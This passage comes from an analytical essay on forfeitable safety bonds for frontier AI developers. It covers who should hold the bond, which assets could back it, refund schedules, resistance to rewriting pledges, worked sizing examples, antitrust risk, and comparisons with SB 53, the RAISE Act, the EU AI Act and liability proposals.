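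The bill also bars a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other. A bond needs this rule, but the rule is too weak on its own, because an auditor can depend on a developer's fees without owning any of its shares. A public body could assign auditors from an approved list, so that they would not lose work for being strict. If developers keep reappointing the same people, or if disputes regularly end in private settlements, the panel has probably become too friendly with developers.

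The holder should not have to exercise any judgement. A bank or trust company would keep the money in a separate legal entity, beyond the reach of the developer and its creditors, and would pay on the panel's written order.

Whoever receives the forfeited bond should have no part in ruling on the breach and no other business with the developer. Victims have the strongest moral claim, but some breaches, such as failing to publish a report, may have no identifiable victims. A charity is easier to find, but a payment to a good cause may make the breach easier to excuse. Paying the money into general public funds avoids that problem, and is suitable as long as the government does not also judge the breach.

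Another option is to give part of the money to whoever exposes the breach. In a system of fine-insured bounties, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, anyone who proves a violation collects the fine, and every possible offender must carry insurance that will pay it, so the insurer also has a reason to watch its client. With a $3 billion bond, a 1% reward would be $30 million, which might persuade an engineer to report that managers had skipped a test. It might also persuade someone to exaggerate, or to keep quiet about a planned breach until after it had happened. Paying more for a warning before release than for proof afterwards would reduce the incentive to wait.

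### The asset

| Asset | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or government debt | The holder already has it | Ties up money the developer could invest |
| Letter of credit | A bank pays when the holder presents the right documents | The bank may refuse to renew it |
| Surety bond | An insurer has a reason to inspect the developer | The insurer may contest the claim |
| The developer's shares | Cost the developer no cash when it posts them | May lose most of their value in a crisis |

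A letter of credit suits a checkable trigger because the bank examines only the documents, not the underlying dispute. The panel's signed order would be enough for the bank to pay. But these letters usually run for a limited time, and a bank may decline to renew one when the developer gets into trouble. The terms should therefore let the holder draw the full amount and hold it as cash if the developer doesn't supply a replacement at least a month before the letter expires.

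A surety bond still deters the developer if the developer can repay the insurer. The insurer's scrutiny can also be valuable, as the Texas drilling law suggests. The holder should check that the insurer has not invested heavily in AI companies.

A young company that is short of cash will be most tempted to post its own shares. Suppose the developer posts shares worth $3 billion and a funding squeeze cuts their price by 60%. The bond is now worth $1.2 billion, just when the developer most needs the revenue from an early release. In a boom, the shares would rise along with the temptation to release early, so they would be a better deterrent then. News of a breach would probably also lower their value before they were forfeited. Shares could supplement a cash bond, perhaps counted at a quarter of their market price, but should not replace it.

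Whatever the asset, the developer must not be able to pass the loss to someone else. If it sold its right to the refund, or borrowed against that right with a loan it didn't have to repay after a forfeiture, it would have its money back and the buyer or lender would bear the risk. Insurance that paid the developer after a forfeiture would have the same effect. The terms should prohibit these arrangements and treat any attempt to make one as a breach. A developer that objects strongly to this clause may be planning to use one of them.

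### When the money comes back

The simplest schedule returns the whole bond on a fixed date, but the developer can wait for that date and release the model the next day. Returning the money in yearly instalments avoids the sudden drop, but it predictably weakens the bond. If $3 billion comes back in three equal parts, only $1 billion is left in the third year, when the models will probably be more capable and more profitable.

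An evergreen bond is safer. It stays in place at its full size until the developer announces that it is withdrawing, and the holder keeps the money for a further period so that old breaches have time to come to light. Choosing the length of that period involves a trade-off. Suppose that a breach has a 50% chance of being established within a year, 80% within two years and 90% within three. Suppose too that a developer in a squeeze values money a year away at two-thirds of money today:

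| Holding period | Chance of establishing a breach in time | What a $3 billion refund is worth today | Expected loss from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | $2.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| 2 years | 80% | $1.33 billion | $1.07 billion |
| 3 years | 90% | $0.89 billion | $0.80 billion |

Two years is the best choice here, by a small margin. Beyond two years, the lower value of a distant refund outweighs the better chance of catching a breach. A more patient developer would justify a longer period. Faster audits help in every case, because they let the holder return the money sooner without missing as many breaches.

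A developer should also be able to earn some of its money back through good conduct. For instance, the holder could pay out the interest each year once the auditor confirms the developer has kept its pledge. This lowers the cost of posting the bond while leaving the principal at risk. An early request for a refund is a warning sign, particularly while the developer is training a powerful model.

### Protection against rewriting

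The signed terms should include the full text of one version of the safety framework, rather than refer to whichever version is current. If the developer later publishes a looser version, it can say its views have changed, but the bond still applies to the original.

State law does not offer this protection. The RAISE Act gives a developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification. The FRONTIER Act's text sets the same deadline for a justification. Both rules make revisions visible, but the developer can act on the new terms before anyone outside has read the reasons for them.

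A bond can instead require notice before the change takes effect. In the earlier example, the model crosses the threshold in October and the safeguards need four more months. With three months' notice, the developer could announce looser terms in October and release the model in January, a month before the safeguards were ready. With six months' notice, it would gain nothing by loosening the terms, because the safeguards would be ready before the change took effect. The notice period therefore needs to be longer than the longest delay the pledge is likely to require.

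A long notice period can also keep mistakes in place. If a threshold is badly designed, the developer may have to spend months on tests that everyone agrees are useless. The panel could approve urgent corrections sooner if the developer shows that the corrections don't weaken protection. Stricter terms could apply immediately.

A developer could give notice on the first day and keep renewing it, so that it was always free to leave its pledge. To prevent this, each notice should name the exact change, give public reasons, and either take effect on a fixed date or lapse. If notices tend to come when a model is close to a threshold, the developer is probably responding to temptation rather than to better science.

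If the pledge has a competitor clause, which allows the developer to relax its safeguards because a rival is careless, the panel should decide whether the clause's conditions are met. The bond should also bind affiliates and anyone who buys the model. Otherwise, the developer could move the release to a sister company.

### Publicity

A secret bond can deter a breach but can't help the developer's reputation. At a minimum, the public should be able to read the terms, see how much the holder has, and find out when a model is under audit. Rulings should include reasons, and the terms should prohibit confidential settlements.

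A kept promise is harder to make visible, because outsiders usually don't know that a developer held back a model at a cost to itself. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer could give the auditor a dated statement estimating what each month of delay will cost. The auditor would check the estimate against forecasts the company had already given its board and investors, then publish a summary once the model was safely released or abandoned. If the summary showed that the developer had given up $4 billion to keep a promise backed by a $3 billion bond, it would be evidence of honesty that a press release could not provide.

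The company may have good reasons to keep some of this private, since details of a dangerous capability could help attackers and launch plans could help rivals. The RAISE Act has a workable rule for the documents it covers. A developer may remove trade secrets and security information, but it must keep the full version for five years and describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why. The panel could see the full version in a dispute.

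RAISE makes its duties additional to those under other laws, and a bond needs a similar clause so that forfeiting it doesn't end the developer's other obligations. The bond is probably displacing reputation if managers start to describe it as a cost of business, or if customers ask how large it is but never read the auditor's reports.

### How large the bond should be

In the continuing example (G = 5 and q = 0.8 after the shock), the developer needs a bond of $4.25 billion if its reputation at stake stays at $2 billion. Suppose that posting the bond on strict public terms raises the reputation at stake to $3.25 billion, because customers would take a panel's ruling more seriously than a newspaper story. A bond of $3 billion is then just enough. If tying up the money costs four percentage points a year, the developer pays $120 million a year instead of $170 million.

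The answer changes much more if breaches become harder to establish:

| Effect of posting on the reputation at stake | Bond needed at q = 0.8, in billions of dollars | Bond needed at q = 0.5, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 2 to 1 | 5.25 | 9.00 |
| Stays at 2 | 4.25 | 8.00 |
| Rises from 2 to 3.25 | 3.00 | 6.75 |

The improvement in reputation reduces the bond by $1.25 billion, but the fall in q increases it by $3.75 billion, three times as much. If holding the bond costs four percentage points a year, that extra $3.75 billion costs $150 million a year. A developer should be willing to spend up to that amount each year on inspections that keep q at 0.8. Each percentage point of q matters more when q is low. Losing one point adds about $80 million to the bond near q = 0.8 and about $200 million near q = 0.5.

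The right-hand column may be too pessimistic, because outsiders can lose trust without waiting for a ruling. Suppose there is still an 80% chance that they conclude there was a breach, but only a 50% chance that the panel establishes it. The developer then loses the original reputation of 2 with probability 0.8 and the additional 1.25, which depends on the ruling, with probability 0.5. The expected loss is 1.6 + 0.625 = 2.225. The bond has to supply the remaining 2.775 of expected loss, so at q = 0.5 it must be 5.55.

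Other adjustments raise the required bond. If the panel has a 2% chance of ruling against an honest developer, the bond has to rise from 3 to about 3.16. If the developer values a distant refund at half its face value, it has to post twice as much.

The rise in reputation from 2 to 3.25 is only an assumption, so a careful drafter would set the bond at 4.25 and treat any rise as a margin for error. If reputation rose as assumed, the developer would have 7.5 at stake, enough to outweigh a temptation of up to $6 billion.

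The bond amount should follow a formula, such as a share of the revenue the developer expects from its next model, with a review before each large training run. The developer's forecasts to investors are useful for estimating that revenue, because the developer has a reason to make them high, whereas it would want to give the panel a low figure. If those forecasts grow much faster than the bond, the bond is probably too small.

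### Posting alone or together

A developer that posts a bond without its rivals can start immediately, choose strict terms, and become more attractive to cautious customers. But if a careless rival releases a comparable model, holding back alone puts the bonded developer at a disadvantage.

If all the leading developers post bonds, this kind of shock becomes less likely. Part of the $5 billion temptation comes from customers who would otherwise leave for a rival. If rivals also hold back and this reduces the temptation by $2 billion, to $3 billion, the developer needs only $3.75 billion at stake in total. With a reputation worth $3.25 billion, a bond of $0.5 billion would be enough.

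But a joint scheme can also make cheating more profitable. As in a cartel, the first company to break its pledge could win customers from all the others. If that were worth $6 billion, each developer would need a bond of $4.25 billion even with the improved reputation. The scheme therefore has to deter a developer from defecting when all the others are complying, which may be when the temptation is greatest.

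Joint posting should also strengthen reputation, because customers of a developer that broke its pledge could switch to one that was still bonded. Developers could start by each signing terms that take effect only when, say, four of the five leading companies have signed. This condition should apply only at the start, because a bond that lapsed whenever a rival left would contain a competitor clause.

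Competition law is a serious obstacle to a joint bond. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. A joint bond would give a plaintiff much stronger evidence than public statements, because competitors would have agreed in writing to pay if they released a product too soon. Although the bond's purpose would be safety, a court might still ask whether it restricted competition more than necessary.

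Separate bonds carry less antitrust risk than a joint contract. An independent body could publish standard terms, and each company could decide for itself whether to sign. The terms should specify safety conditions and avoid common launch dates, prices or output limits. Companies should give their launch plans to the auditor, not to one another. These steps don't guarantee immunity from antitrust law, particularly if the companies negotiate the terms together or make their bonds depend on one another's signatures.

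A law requiring bonds would give the companies a stronger defence, because they would be obeying the government rather than a private agreement. Congress has considered narrower measures. The Congressional Record contains an amendment to the 2027 defence bill, from Senators Schiff and Banks, on collaboration over "adversarial threats and AI security risks". Sharing information about attacks is very different from agreeing on when to release a model, so a bond scheme would need its own legal authority.

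### What current laws would add

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both penalise developers for failing to follow their own published frameworks. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. The RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only New York's attorney general can bring a case under RAISE, and developers can still rewrite their frameworks.

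The European Union's AI Act has a much higher limit. Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies to breaches of the Act's rules, which include duties to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to breaches of a voluntary pledge. A developer would need an annual turnover of $100 billion for the maximum fine to equal the $3 billion bond in the example.

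In Congress, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would set daily penalties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day for breaking the main duties, including the duty to comply with a published framework. Defying an emergency order to stop or restrict a model would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, would be a crime. A single violation would take 3,000 days to reach $3 billion at the lower rate, or 300 days at the higher one. A developer that released a model four months early would face about $120 million, a small part of its $5 billion gain.

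*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would let the government block dangerous models, which is more reliable than any penalty if officials act in time. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would create a clear trigger for a bond because anyone could check whether a model had been approved. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would not apply for 18 months. A voluntary bond could cover part of that gap.

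The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise civil penalties as well as emergency powers, but their announcement gives no amounts for the penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Developers are also trying to influence the legislation. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged a draft that Anthropic had circulated much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A developer drafting its own bond would have a similar interest in mild terms.

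### Proposals that pay for harm

Other proposals involve far larger sums but would not penalise a breach that does no harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a model law that would make developers pay for catastrophic harm from their models, even without proof of negligence. The threshold is at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The institute's product liability bill has no such threshold, and it would make a developer's testing relevant to whether a model was defective.

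Catastrophe bonds share this limitation, and the money at risk belongs to investors. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money each year and would want to be paid that 2% plus four to six times as much for taking the risk, so developers would pay 10–14% of the cover each year. Five developers paying about $10 million each per year could support $350–500 million of cover.

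AI Frontiers also proposes using an independent safety index to charge careless developers more. This could encourage steady improvement, but it would do little to deter a developer that stood to gain a lot from a breach. If a breach doubled a developer's payment from $10 million to $20 million a year, the extra $10 million would take 500 years to add up to $5 billion. The cover could still help victims, whereas a forfeitable bond might not.

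AI risk bonds are a related idea in which the developer writes the definition of the bad outcome before selling the bond. Investors would demand a higher return if the definition looked weak or the model looked dangerous. The outcome could be that a model departs from its safety policy, which makes the bond more like a pledge, but the model must also have caused harm or seriously misled people. Investors again lose the principal if the outcome occurs, and the developer's own penalty is having to pay more to borrow.

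| Arrangement | Amount | What leads to payment | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Breach of the law or the developer's own framework | Developer |
| RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Breach of the law or the developer's own framework | Developer |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Breach of the Act | Developer |
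| FRONTIER Act, July version | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Breach of the law, the framework or an order | Developer |
| Model liability bills | Depends on the damage | Harm | Developer, and sometimes other companies |
| Catastrophe bonds | $350–500 million at first | A specified catastrophe | Investors |
| AI risk bonds | Set by each issuer | A harmful outcome defined in advance | Investors |
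| Fine-insured bounties | Set by law | A proven violation | Insurer at first |
| Forfeitable safety bond | $3 billion in the example | Breach of the pledge | Developer |

Only the last row describes money that a developer sets aside in advance and loses if it breaks its pledge. The state laws punish the same conduct, but the penalties are much smaller and are collected afterwards. A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to post a bond to get a licence to release frontier models, as AI Frontiers suggests for catastrophe bonds.

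It is unclear whether any frontier developer has posted a forfeitable bond behind a safety pledge. A company could do so in a private contract with a customer or an insurer, and the public might never hear of it. Anyone told that such a bond exists should ask for the signed terms and the holder's written confirmation of the amount it holds. A company that can offer only its own promise to pay has a self-bond, like those of the coal companies that went bankrupt.
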